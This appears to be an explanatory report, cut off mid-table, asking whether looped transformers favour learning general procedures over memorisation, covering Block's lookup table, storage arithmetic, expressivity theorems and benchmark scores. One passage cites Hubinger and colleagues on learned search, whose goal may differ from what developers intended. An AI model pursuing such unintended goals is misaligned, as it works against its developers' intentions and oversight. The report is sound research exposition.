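# Do language models learn general procedures or memorise? The case for looped models, and how to test it

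## What is the difference between learning a procedure and memorising answers?

A language model is a computer program that receives a piece of text and predicts how it continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models, and people use them for arithmetic, programming, legal questions and other tasks that normally take some working out. A model may produce a correct answer by reproducing one it stored in training, or by carrying out a procedure that would also give correct answers to questions it has never seen. It is impossible to tell which happened from a single correct answer, but how far anyone should trust the model on a new question depends on it.

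The difference also matters for model design. In 2025 the designers of a looped model, which passes its input through the same few layers many times, suggested that using a lot of computation but few stored numbers would push a model towards learning general procedures. To judge that idea, we need to define some terms and decide what would count as evidence.

### Parameters, layers and compute

Language models process text in tokens, which can be whole words or fragments. For example, GPT-4 splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, 2024). In training, a program gives the model the start of a passage, and the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program then adjusts the model slightly so that it would have given the actual next token a higher probability. It repeats this over an enormous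 body of writing. This report calls that writing "standard data" if it consists of ordinary text, code and mathematics, without specially written demonstrations of reasoning.

The numbers that the program adjusts are the model's parameters, which are arranged in layers and hold whatever the model has stored. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers. Each layer updates the list, partly using information from earlier tokens, and passes it to the next layer. The model computes its prediction from the output of the last layer. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations this takes. An ordinary model has separate parameters for every layer, so adding layers increases both the number of parameters and the compute.

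This training doesn't reward one way of finding the next token over another. If "3 + 5 = 8" appears thousands of times, a model can predict the 8 by storing the line or by adding. Large networks have enough capacity to store many answers. Millière and Buckner point to experiments in which networks learned labels for millions of items that researchers had assigned at random, so there was no principle to find.

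### Looped models

A looped model can use more compute without adding parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) write k⊗L for a block of k layers applied L times. If f is the block, the model computes f(f(…f(x)…)), using the same parameters each time. A 4⊗6 model has an effective depth of 24 layers but only four layers' worth of parameters. Saunshi and colleagues compare each looped model with two ordinary ones.

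| Model | Parameters | Compute per token | Effective depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4⊗6, looped | 4 layers | 24 layers | 24 |
| 4⊗1, parameter-matched | 4 layers | 4 layers | 4 |
| 24⊗1, compute-matched | 24 layers | 24 layers | 24 |

If 4⊗6 does better than 4⊗1, the improvement comes from the extra passes, because both models have the same storage capacity. The gap between 4⊗6 and 24⊗1 measures how much performance the looped model loses by having a sixth of the parameters.

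*A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a now common layout for looped models, in which opening layers prepare the input, a shared block runs repeatedly and closing layers produce the prediction. Some designs fix the number of passes, while others stop once another pass hardly changes anything. The intermediate results stay inside the model as lists of numbers, so the survey calls this latent reasoning. Many chatbots also write out intermediate steps as text before they answer, which is called chain of thought.

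### An addition table with six cells missing

To add two numbers modulo 7, add them as usual, divide by 7 and keep the remainder. For example, 3 plus 5 is 8, which leaves a remainder of 1. If both numbers range from 0 to 6, the full addition table has 49 cells. Saunshi and colleagues use this arithmetic in one of their synthetic tests, where random guessing gets about 14% of answers right.

Suppose a trainer shows a learner 43 of the cells and withholds six: 0+4, 6+3, 2+5, 4+4, 3+5 and 5+3. At least three kinds of learner can reproduce the 43 without a mistake.

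A lookup table stores the answer for each of the 43 cells. For an empty cell, it copies the answer from the cell to the left, whose second number is one smaller.

A set of partial rules needs less storage. Adding 0 changes nothing, adding 1 moves one step up the scale, adding 6 moves one step down, and the order of the two numbers doesn't matter. These rules and eight stored sums cover all 43 training cells. For any cell they don't cover, this learner also copies from the left.

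An algorithm adds the two numbers and subtracts 7 if the result is 7 or more.

| Withheld cell | Correct answer | Lookup table | Partial rules | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 + 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 + 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 + 5 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 + 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 + 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 + 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

All three get every training cell right. Of the six withheld cells, the lookup table gets none right, the partial rules get three and the algorithm gets all six. The training data don't determine how to fill the withheld cells, because all 7⁶ (117,649) ways of filling them fit the 43 known cells. How a network fills them depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its architecture and training method to favour one solution among the many that fit. The 2025 suggestion about looped models is a claim about inductive bias.

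Memorisation means producing an answer from stored material specific to that case. A model that memorises should therefore succeed on the cases it saw in training and fail on others, apart from lucky guesses. *Representation in large language models* (2025) illustrates this with the multiplication table from school, which has no answer for 13×12 if it ends at 12×12.

A procedure is a computation that gives correct answers across a class of inputs, including inputs absent from training. If a model has learned one, withholding a cell from training should not change its answer for that cell. We have to specify the class, though. The algorithm above subtracts 7 at most once, which is enough for all 49 cells but turns 8+9 into 10. A version that keeps subtracting 7 until the result is below 7 correctly gives 3. Both are procedures, but the first works for a narrower class of inputs, and no test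 within the table can distinguish them.

An abstraction drops what varies between cases and keeps what they have in common. A learner that treats the cells 4+4, 3+5 and 5+3 alike, as "sum 8", is using an abstraction. It should get all three right or all three wrong, and correcting it on 4+4 should also change its answers to the other two. The partial rules happen to miss all three cells, but correcting them on 4+4 would not change their answer to 3+5.

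### Between recall and algorithm

The partial rules can be mistaken for a general procedure. A tester who had withheld only 0+4, 6+3 and 2+5 would have seen a perfect score and might well have concluded that the learner could add. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) rejects the sceptical view that language models work this way throughout, storing answers to a great many questions and stretching them to new prompts with shallow heuristics. Part of its case is a 2023 experiment on modular addition, in which a network first memorised its training examples, then acquired a general algorithm, and only afterwards lost the memorised material. One network can therefore hold both solutions for a while, and whether it appears to recall answers or follow a procedure may depend on when in training it is tested. However, the network was trained on arithmetic problems, so the experiment doesn't show what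 a model does with standard data.

Another intermediate case is a procedure that works on stored facts. In *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?*, the computer scientist Hector Levesque imagines a person who cannot add, shut in a room with an instruction book. The person receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers and must return their sums. The book, which Levesque calls Book B, contains a 10×10 table of single-digit sums and instructions for using it to add a digit to a running total, work down a column and carry to the next column on the left. The person looks up each single-digit sum without understanding it. Levesque still holds that anyone who memorises Book B has learned to add. This seems right, because the instructions work for any such list and extend easily to longer ones.

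The modulo-7 table can also be part of a procedure. Someone who has memorised all 49 cells can add twenty numbers modulo 7 by looking up the sum of the first two, then the sum of that result and the third, and so on for nineteen lookups. A table with a separate entry for every list of twenty would need 7²⁰ cells, about 8 × 10¹⁶. Answering 3+5 from the small table is plain memorisation, but adding a list takes a procedure that uses the table at each step. Levesque's judgement also depends on the task. He considers a person with a device that stores the sum of every pair of ten-digit numbers to be adding, in a somewhat eccentric style, when they use it step by step on a list of twenty. If the task is only ever to add two such numbers, he considers them to be reading off answers.

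A model can also learn a procedure from an existing explanation. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, includes ideas and algorithms among the things that models memorise, alongside verbatim text, facts and writing styles. A model's training data may well include a textbook explanation of modular arithmetic. Reciting that explanation is recall, but applying it correctly to 4+4, and to cells that appear in no textbook, meets the definition of a procedure, wherever the rule came from. The rule's origin does affect any claim that the model discovered it, a claim closely related to the next term.

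### Why a meta-strategy is a stronger claim

A meta-strategy is a procedure for choosing or building procedures across different kinds of problem. Given a table with gaps, a learner with a meta-strategy might look for a regular change from one cell to the next, check it against all the known cells, try another if it fails, and fill the gaps using one that fits. This learner could complete the modulo-7 addition table, as well as an addition table modulo 11 or a multiplication table modulo 7, where each row increases by its own fixed step.

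A perfect score on the six withheld cells is good evidence that a model has learned a procedure but almost no evidence that it has learned a meta-strategy, since a model that can only do addition modulo 7 would get the same score. To test for a meta-strategy, the tester has to change the kind of problem and use rules that were not in the training data. Even then, a model that had memorised many procedures could look versatile without building any new ones, if it chose among them using a simple cue such as the words "modulo 11". To rule this out, the tester needs problems that no memorised procedure fits, worded without such cues. It would also help to find the same internal computation at work on quite different problems, and to show that disrupting it spoils the answers to all of them.

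The idea has long been hard to define. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block proposed that intelligence requires a certain "richness" of information processing. Block suggested that this richness may involve applying "abstract principles of problem solving, learning, etc.", but admitted to having little more to say about what it is. The paper's main aim was to describe a machine that clearly lacks it.

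### Block's lookup table and the reply from size

Block argued against the view that intelligence is simply the capacity to respond sensibly to whatever anyone says. This view derives from Alan Turing's test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. People can type only so many sentences in an hour-long test, so the number of possible conversations is finite, though vast. A large team of programmers could in principle go through them all and record those in which one party's contributions make sense. The machine stores these recordings. When the judge types a sentence A, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types out its second sentence, B. When the judge replies with C, the machine searches for conversations that begin with A, B, C, and it continues this way until the hour ends.

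This machine would respond sensibly to any remark, but its programmers thought of every reply in advance, and Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that intelligence depends partly on how a system produces its behaviour, and that no behavioural capacity is enough by itself. Block's machine is like the small example with all 49 cells in the table. When no cell is withheld, the table and the algorithm give the same answers everywhere, so no question can distinguish them.

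Philosophers later nicknamed the machine Blockhead. Millière and Buckner use it as the null hypothesis for language models, which is that a model only retrieves stored answers. They think the evidence refutes this hypothesis, but they grant that models sometimes reproduce long stretches of their training text.

Such a table would be too large to build, as Block's own arithmetic shows. The psychologist George Miller estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of twenty words. If 10¹⁵ of them make sense (a figure Block chose arbitrarily) and an hour's conversation uses a hundred, the machine needs 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, more than there are particles in the universe. Block held that his argument still stood, because the view he was attacking concerned the concept of intelligence, and a merely possible counterexample is enough to refute a claim about a concept.

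Size matters much more when testing an actual machine. In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) calculated how long a pure memoriser could keep up a conversation. Each additional bit of conversation doubles the number of conversations the table must cover, so a store of S bits is exhausted after roughly log₂ S bits. Shieber put the capacity of the whole universe at no more than 10²⁰⁰ bits, which limits the conversation to about 670 bits, or some 140 words of English. That is less than a minute of speech. Even if the capacity estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit would rise only to about 800 words. In the supplement to *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) also accounted for the time signals take to cross so large a memory, and arrived at a limit of about 27 seconds. For a store one mile in radius with a realistic data density,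 the limit is under six seconds.

A tester cannot ask every possible question, but Shieber argues that success on a random sample is strong evidence against a much smaller table of memorised answers. If a machine responds correctly to at most half of all possible questions, the probability that it gets three quarters of k randomly chosen questions right is below e^(−k/16), which is about 1 in 500 for a hundred questions and 1 in 10²⁷ for a thousand. Success on the sample therefore strongly suggests success across the whole range, which would require a table too large to exist. Levesque's summation room illustrates both points. A lookup table for lists of twenty ten-digit numbers would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, while the universe has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ atoms by Levesque's generous count. A table with only 10²⁰ of the entries would almost certainly lack a list drawn at random.

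McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, objects to Block on other grounds. Instead of a team of writers, an automatic process might produce the giant table by transforming a computational model of a mind. McDermott argues that we should then credit the table with whatever mental states we would credit to the original program. Similarly, one could run the modulo-7 algorithm on all 49 pairs, keep the results and delete the algorithm. Whether such a table inherits any intelligence is open to dispute, but it does not inherit the algorithm's ability to handle a pair that nobody ran, and that ability is what matters for distinguishing a procedure from memorised answers.

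### What behaviour can still establish

The reply that a table of answers would be too large assumes that the questions come from a very large range and are chosen at random. Tests of language models often fail to meet one or both conditions. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 99, so a model could store every sum, and Levesque accepts that a table can fake small cases. Published test questions are also not chosen at random. If they or close copies of them were in the training data (known as contamination), a high score may reflect only that earlier exposure. Shieber describes a similar failure, the "cooked demo", in which the questioner stays within a line of conversation that the machine's makers prepared.

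The size argument also doesn't rule out a program that mixes stored replies with tricks. Block suggested that a machine no better at conversation than most people might combine a fairly small store of replies with tricks like those of Joseph Weizenbaum's program from the 1960s. That program imitated a psychiatrist in about two hundred lines of code, largely by picking out words such as "father" and answering with a stock question. Levesque would reply that a method which takes numbers apart, draws on no outside help and gets every list right deserves to be called addition, however odd it looks. That is persuasive for sums, where the correct answer to every possible question is known, but much less so for open conversation, where Levesque argues only by comparison.

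A tester can still rule out pure recall by controlling which cases the learner sees and drawing the test from a range too large to store. The tester can also find where a patchwork of narrow rules fails by withholding cases that such rules get wrong, such as 4+4 in the small table. Behavioural tests cannot distinguish two computations that agree on every input anyone can try, and the only way to tell them apart is to examine the model's internal states.

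## Why would few parameters and much computation favour general procedures?

In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) gave several reasons for building a looped model, most of them practical. For example, it needs no specially written demonstrations of reasoning, and it takes less memory than a model that writes out long chains of thought. They also wrote that by making the model heavy on compute and light on parameters, "we hope to set a strong prior" (an inductive bias) towards solving problems "by learning meta-strategies, logic and abstraction, instead of memorizing".

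The model has 3.5 billion parameters and only eight distinct layers. Two layers prepare the input, four form the loop and two produce the prediction. In training, the loop ran 32 times on average, which gives an effective depth of 2 + 4×32 + 2 = 132 layers.

Geiping and colleagues backed their hope with a reference to earlier recurrent networks that had learned complex algorithms, but they didn't set out an argument. One way to rebuild it uses four premises:

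1. Storage is limited. A model with fewer parameters can hold less material specific to particular cases.
2. A procedure is shorter than a table of its results, so it yields more correct answers for the space it takes up.
3. Many problems need a long series of steps more than they need stored content, and repeating a block adds steps without adding storage.
4. A block that runs many times has to be useful on every pass, which pushes training towards an operation that works on many different intermediate results.

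If all four premises hold, a looped model should learn a procedure in some cases where an ordinary model with the same compute would memorise. Only the one about reuse is specific to loops, and the other three apply to any deep model with few parameters.

### How much storage would a table of sums need?

Saunshi and colleagues trained small models to add lists of three-digit numbers without showing any working, as in 315 + 120 + 045 + 824 = 1304. A model could in principle do this from a table with one entry for every possible list.

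There are 1,000 × 1,000 = 10⁶ possible lists of two numbers. Each sum lies between 0 and 1,998, so it fits in 11 bits (2¹¹ = 2,048), and the whole table takes 11 million bits. In experiments, trained models could store about 2 bits per parameter, so the table would occupy 5.5 million parameters. Tables for longer lists would need far more.

| Numbers added | Possible lists | Bits per sum | Parameters for the table |
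|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10⁶ | 11 | 5.5 million |
| 3 | 10⁹ | 12 | 6 billion |
| 4 | 10¹² | 12 | 6 trillion |
| 8 | 10²⁴ | 13 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ |

A smaller table could store each combination of numbers once, whatever their order. Four numbers have up to 24 orders, so this would reduce the 6 trillion parameters to about 250 billion, still roughly 70 times the size of Geiping and colleagues' model. By contrast, the column addition in Levesque's Book B needs only a hundred single-digit sums and a rule for carrying.

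A limit on storage therefore matters only for some tasks. A model with 3.5 billion parameters could store every sum of two three-digit numbers in less than 0.2% of its capacity, so lack of space would not push it to learn to add them. A table of the sums of three such numbers would exceed its capacity.

### A model need only store its training examples

The calculation above compares a procedure with a complete table, but training rewards correct predictions only on the training examples. Suppose a training set contains a million sums of four numbers. Each example takes 40 bits for the four numbers and 12 for their sum, so the whole set takes 52 million bits, or 26 million parameters at 2 bits each. A model with that much spare capacity could reproduce every training example without being able to add. Limited storage prevents this only when the training examples don't fit.

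Models trained on standard data have far too few parameters to store all of it. The smaller of the Ouro models, a looped family discussed in *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 7.7 trillion tokens. At 2 bits per parameter, a model of that size, looped or not, can hold 2.8 billion bits, or about 0.0004 bits per training token. Storing even one bit per token would take nearly 4 trillion parameters. The ordinary 24-layer model that Saunshi and colleagues used for comparison was also far too small to store its training data, with 1 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens.

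So scarcity of parameters alone doesn't single out looped models. It doesn't prevent memorisation either, because a model that is short of space can still keep the most common facts and phrases and do badly on the rest. The parameter-matched comparison model, 4⊗1, has the same storage as a 4⊗6 model but far fewer steps in which to run a procedure. If scarcity were enough, both would learn the same procedures. The hypothesis therefore has to be that scarcity and extra steps together favour general procedures.

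Gao and colleagues note that looping a model N times multiplies its training compute by about N, and that spending the same compute on N times as many parameters usually gives a better model. By their count, the model with 3.5 billion parameters and 32 passes should be compared with an ordinary model with 112 billion parameters. This seems too high, because only about 1.5 billion of the parameters are inside the loop, and Geiping and colleagues put the equivalent at 50 billion. Either way, a developer with a fixed amount of compute gives up a great deal of storage by looping. This is an objection to building looped models, but it doesn't show that existing ones lack the inductive bias.

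### Does a small model have to be a simple one?

The premise that procedures are shorter than tables has a formal counterpart in statistics, the principle of minimum description length. Under this principle, one chooses the hypothesis H that minimises L(H) + L(D | H), where L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data D once the hypothesis is known. When a rule fits the data with a few exceptions, L(H) is small and L(D | H) covers only the list of exceptions. A lookup table has a large L(H) because the table itself contains all the data.

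This principle favours a procedure when the data cover many cases, but it may favour a table when they cover few. In the modulo-7 table, each answer takes log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, so the 43 training cells take about 121 bits. That is about as much as 15 characters of code, and a program that adds modulo 7 could easily be longer. The table for addition modulo 1,000 has a million cells of about 10 bits each, but the program for it is barely longer than the one for modulo 7.

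The description-length argument is harder to apply to neural networks, because the number of parameters only sets an upper limit on the description length of what a network has learned. For example, a network with a billion parameters that are all zero has a very short description. Looping lowers the limit, since four layers and the instruction "repeat six times" describe a 4⊗6 model completely, while a 24⊗1 model may need all 24 layers written out. However, training won't necessarily produce the solution with the shortest description, and the 24-layer model could learn one with an equally short description.

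Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, list several sources of a bias towards simplicity, including limited capacity and sharing parameters between different parts of a network, as a loop does. They also cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data even without a penalty for complexity, a tendency that doesn't depend on a shortage of parameters.

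A follow-up post, *Inductive biases stick around*, argues that larger models can be simpler than smaller ones. Its argument is based on double descent, in which a network's error on new data can fall as the network grows, rise again around the size at which it can just fit all its training data, and then fall once more. One explanation is that a network with barely enough capacity has few ways to fit the data, most of them complicated, while a bigger network has many, and training can settle on a simple one. If so, removing parameters could make the learned function more complicated. This concern applies most directly to networks that can fit their training data almost perfectly, and a model with a tiny fraction of a bit per training token is far from that point. Even so, fewer parameters may not mean a simpler function.

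### What can a loop compute?

The premise about serial steps has the most mathematical support. Most of the theorems concern what a model could compute with suitable parameters. The survey *Looped Transformers* (Le, Doan and colleagues, 2026) separates these results from learning guarantees, which state when training will find such parameters.

Addition modulo 7 shows why a loop can be effective. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5, 6, 2, 5, 5, 4 and 1. Adding neighbours in pairs gives 1, 1, 3 and 5. A second round gives 2 and 1, and a third gives 3, the correct total. Each round applies the same operation and halves the length of the list, so n numbers take about log₂ n rounds. Adding twenty numbers one at a time takes nineteen additions in a row, while adding them in pairs takes five rounds.

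Saunshi and colleagues proved a general version for groups. A group is a set of items with a well-behaved rule for combining any two of them into another, such as the numbers 0 to 6 under addition modulo 7. A single layer looped about log₂ n times can combine n items from any finite group G. The layer needs a hidden width of |G|² + 6⌈log₂|G|⌉, where |G| is the number of items in the group. |G|² is also the number of cells in the group's combination table, which is 49 for addition modulo 7 and a million for addition modulo 1,000, so the layer has room for the full table. As with Levesque's Book B, the procedure can use stored results, and the loop lets it reuse them.

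*A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves a similar result for deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network. The model begins with the pairs of points that are directly linked. The first pass of the loop finds every pair joined by a route of up to two links, by checking whether some midpoint connects them. The second pass joins those routes to find routes of up to four links, and each further pass doubles the length. For 128 points, this takes seven passes through a two-layer block, plus 18 layers outside the loop, for a total of 32 layers. The method needs little depth but a lot of memory, because its workspace for n points is n³ blank tokens, or about 2.1 million for 128 points.

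Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve this problem for networks of every size. Making the model wider doesn't help unless the width grows faster than any polynomial in the input length. This supports the premise that steps matter more than storage for some problems.

A looped model can also imitate written reasoning. Saunshi and colleagues proved that it can reproduce the result of m steps of another model's chain of thought in m passes. The input ends with m blank tokens. On each pass, a counter lets the model update only one new position, which takes the result from the position before it, much as a language model writes its next token. Le and colleagues note that the construction also uses additional positions, a wider internal state and more attention heads, so extra depth alone doesn't account for the result. Zhou and Lu (2026) show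 in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* that a looped model of constant size can also pack L steps of a computation into each token it writes, which shortens the written chain by a factor of L.

*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) gives an upper bound on what looping can add. If one pass is equivalent to a logic circuit of a certain depth, r passes are equivalent to a circuit at most about r times as deep. A companion paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025), shows that with blank tokens and a modest number of passes, a transformer can solve the problems that parallel computers can solve quickly. Chain of thought can do more if standard conjectures are true, because it can take many more steps in sequence.

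Memory also limits what a loop can compute. *Chain-of-Thought and Compressed Looped Transformers* (Zhang, 2026) considers loops that carry only a small state from one pass to the next. A state of s slots, each with d numbers of p bits, holds s×d×p bits, so running the loop more times adds computation but not memory. Under another unproven assumption, if the state grows only very slowly with the input, such a loop cannot solve certain step-by-step problems that a written chain of thought can, such as working out the output of a logic circuit. The limit doesn't apply to the model that Geiping and colleagues built, which keeps a separate state of 5,280 numbers for every token of its input.

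None of these theorems shows that a looped model has an advantage over an ordinary one of the same effective depth. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a model looped a fixed number of times is a special case of an ordinary model, with repeated layers. A 24⊗1 model can therefore compute anything that a 4⊗6 model can. The theorems help to explain why 4⊗6 might outperform 4⊗1, but if 4⊗6 learns a procedure where 24⊗1 memorises, the difference must come from training.

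### Does reuse force a block to be general?

To apply the same operation ten times, an ordinary network has to learn it ten times, in ten separate sets of parameters, while a looped model has to learn it only once. Le and colleagues describe how, during training, the corrections from the different passes add up on the same parameters, and every change to the block affects all of its passes. Training therefore tends not to favour changes that help on one pass but harm the others.

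However, another theorem by Saunshi and colleagues shows that a reused block need not do the same job each time. A single layer looped L times can exactly imitate an ordinary L-layer model with R distinct layers, if it has R times as many attention heads and roughly R times the hidden width. The wide layer holds all R original layers side by side and applies a different one on each pass. Such a block could therefore store different memorised material for pass 3 and pass 17. But it would have little or no storage advantage over the original model, and a narrower block has less room for separate jobs, so the theorem is mainly a problem for the premise when the block is wide.

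The design of the loop can make specialisation harder. Geiping and colleagues started the loop from a random state and varied the number of passes during training, so the block could not rely on a fixed schedule. They also fed the original input into the block on every pass. They compared this to gradient descent, which improves a guess through repeated small corrections and uses the data for each one. A method for finding the square root of 2 works in the same way. It replaces a guess g with the average of g and 2/g, so a guess of 1 becomes 1.5, then about 1.417, then about 1.414. Every step applies the same rule and needs the number 2.

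In one variant, the team gave the block an input indicating the current pass, and those models could not extrapolate. This is some of the most direct evidence for the premise about reuse, because the variant made it easier for the block to act differently on each pass. However, the evidence is only a brief remark about preliminary experiments, and it concerns running the loop for longer rather than solving new kinds of problem.

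A block can also be useful on every pass without performing a long computation. For example, it could find the answer after five passes and leave it unchanged for the remaining 27, and the design encourages the state to settle. The repeated operation may also be only a lookup of one stored fact after another.

### What does training actually find?

Merrill and Sabharwal tested whether their theory predicts what models learn. They gave models a sequence of rearrangements of five objects, each drawn from a set of 60, and asked for the combined rearrangement after each one. They trained models of various sizes on 100 million such sequences and measured how far into a sequence each model stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling that distance took about 4.8 more layers, while doubling the width of a six-layer model added only about seven items. Depth therefore mattered far more than width, as the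 theory predicts. But every model had separate parameters for each layer, so the experiment supports adding depth but doesn't test whether loops provide the same benefit.

Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, look for an explanation in the loss landscape. The loss measures how bad a model's predictions are. If each setting of the parameters is a point on a map and the loss is its height, training is a walk downhill. Gong and colleagues compare this landscape to a river valley, where the loss changes slowly along the river and quickly up the sides. They conjecture that ordinary models produce U-shaped valleys, with a broad, flat floor where training gets stuck, while looped models produce V-shaped valleys, with a narrow channel where training bounces between the sides and gets pushed further downstream, towards more complex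 patterns.

The paper makes the second part of this more precise by describing the valley in terms of its curvatures λ₁, λ₂ and so on, one for each direction across it. In a simplified landscape, the greatest possible push along the river is proportional to the sum of 1/λ over these directions. Two directions with curvature 1 give a sum of 2. If one of them has curvature 0.1 instead, the sum is 11. A valley with some gentle directions can therefore push training much further along the river. The theorems assume that looped models have valleys of this kind, and the evidence for that assumption comes from measurements on very small networks.

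In the main experiment, the ordinary network applied a single attention layer once and the looped network applied it three times. Both had to predict the last token of short artificial sequences. They did equally well on common sequences, but on rare ones the ordinary network stopped improving early, while the looped network improved from about 45% to 55% late in training. This comparison doesn't isolate looping, because the looped network also had three times the depth. The scores are also for the training data, so better results on rare sequences could partly reflect better memorisation. Gong and colleagues also report that looped models handle longer sequences better, which is more relevant to the hypothesis. Their landscape account is a reasonable conjecture about why looped models might train differently, but testing it would require a comparison with an ordinary network that has three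 separate layers.

Looping might also make some procedures harder to learn. Next-token training directly corrects a model's predictions but not its intermediate states. Zhou and Lu conjecture that the more steps a model performs within a single token, the harder it will be for this kind of training to find those steps, even though suitable parameters exist. They give no experimental evidence for this. Saunshi and colleagues report a bias towards reasoning in looped models trained on ordinary text, but call its cause an open question.

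### Ordinary networks with room to spare

Large ordinary networks often learn general procedures even when they have enough parameters to memorise their training examples. The network trained on modular addition first memorised its examples, so it had room for them, yet further training still led it to a general algorithm.

The addition experiment by Saunshi and colleagues gives a cleaner comparison. On lists of 32 three-digit numbers, a single layer looped twelve times got 99.6% of the sums right, and an ordinary twelve-layer model got 100%. The test lists were random, so almost none can have appeared in training. The ordinary model learned to add despite having twelve times as many layer parameters. A single layer applied once had as many parameters as the looped model but got almost no sums right. For this task, then, learning to add depended on having enough steps, and having few parameters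 was neither necessary nor sufficient.

Harder problems gave a similar result. The team generated chains of arithmetic modulo 7, modelled on school word problems, in which each quantity depends on others. An ordinary eight-layer model and a single layer looped eight times both scored 73.2%, and two layers looped four times scored 73.6%. The looped models reached the same accuracy with fewer parameters, but they only matched an ordinary model that used the same amount of compute, so this result doesn't show that they have a stronger tendency to learn procedures.

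Storage is limited and procedures are often shorter than tables, but ordinary networks can find procedures even when they aren't short of space. There is good evidence that serial steps are needed, but separate layers can supply them too. The argument that looped models have a special bias towards general procedures therefore rests mostly on reuse, the premise with the least evidence.

### Compression, speed and learned search

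Hubinger and colleagues made a closely related argument six years before the hope about looped models. They asked when training would produce a system that itself searches through possible actions or plans for one that meets some goal. They were concerned about safety, because the system's goal might differ from the one its developers intended. A learned search is also a good candidate for a meta-strategy, since the same search can construct solutions to many problems.

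Their example is a maze. Listing every turn in a long, complicated maze takes a lot of space, while a general method for solving any maze takes little. If training favours short descriptions strongly enough, it might produce the general method even when the training data contain only that one maze. A preference for fast computation has the opposite effect, because following a stored list is quicker than searching. They therefore suggest that penalising length favours learned search and penalising running time works against it. A looped model with few parameters and many passes seems to favour learned search on both counts.

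They also give a simple model of the effect of variety in the training data. Suppose training has P units of effort to divide among N kinds of problem, each needing a different solution. Building a search that contributes x units to every kind of problem takes f(x) units, and the rest goes equally into ready-made solutions for each kind. Each kind then receives (P − f(x))/N + x units. For example, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be 10x. With five kinds of problem, it is best to build no search and put 200 units into each kind. With a hundred kinds, ready-made solutions provide only 10 units each, while putting all the effort into search provides 100. Standard training data contain very many kinds of problem, so according to this model they should favour search in both ordinary and looped models.

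The match with looped models is not perfect. Geiping and colleagues drew the number of passes at random during training, and most draws were below the average of 32. Training would often have cut short a method that needed all 32 passes to give a good answer, so it put some pressure on the model to be fast. Hubinger and colleagues also argue that greater capacity makes learned search more likely in one respect, because a larger model has more algorithms available to it. Training proceeds by small improvements, so it may never reach an algorithm that is useless until most of it is in place. Reducing the number of parameters may therefore increase the reward for finding a compact method but also make such a method harder to find.

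## Do looped models trained on ordinary text reason better than they remember?

If having few parameters and making many passes makes a model more likely to learn procedures, a looped model trained on ordinary text should lose little on questions that require reasoning and more on questions that require stored facts. Several teams have trained such models, with between 200 million and 3.5 billion parameters, and published scores on both kinds of question. These scores are indirect evidence, since a model can sometimes answer a maths problem from memory. Their meaning also depends on which ordinary model the looped one is compared with.

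### Inside the 3.5-billion-parameter model

The eight layers of the model that Geiping and colleagues trained form an entry block P, a loop block R and an exit block C. For input tokens x and r passes through the loop, the model computes:

- e = P(x)
- s₀ = random numbers
- sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, 2, …, r
- p = C(sᵣ)

P turns each token into a list of numbers, e. On every pass, a trained matrix in R merges e with the state from the previous pass, and the four layers process the result. C turns the final state into p, the probabilities for the next token.

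The training program chose the number of passes, r, by drawing τ from a normal distribution with mean log 32 − 1/8 and standard deviation 1/2, then drawing from a Poisson distribution with mean e^τ and adding 1. About half of the draws give fewer than 30 passes, and roughly one in forty gives more than 75. To save memory, the program computed updates to the loop's weights from only the last eight passes.

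These equations don't force a model to use its loop. In one of two failed early runs, the model learned to ignore the incoming state and predicted text equally well with one pass and with 32. The team had to change how the layers rescale their numbers and lower the learning rate before extra passes made a difference.

The successful run used 795 billion tokens, usually rounded to 800 billion. The team skewed the data heavily towards code and mathematics, hoping to encourage reasoning, and mixed in some instruction examples. So the training text, though close to standard data, favoured reasoning over general knowledge from the start.

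### A twin with a sixteenth of the compute

For comparison, the team trained a second model that had the same layers and data mixture but used R only once. They stopped training it at 180 billion tokens, so the fair comparison is with the looped model at that point.

| Test | Twin, 180 billion tokens | Looped, 180 billion tokens | Looped, 800 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths problems) | 1.8 | 9.0 | 34.8 |
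| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 27.0 | 29.2 | 38.2 |
| SciQ (science facts) | 73.2 | 80.6 | 93.5 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 37.3 | 48.8 | 65.2 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 24.2 | 25.6 | 31.4 |

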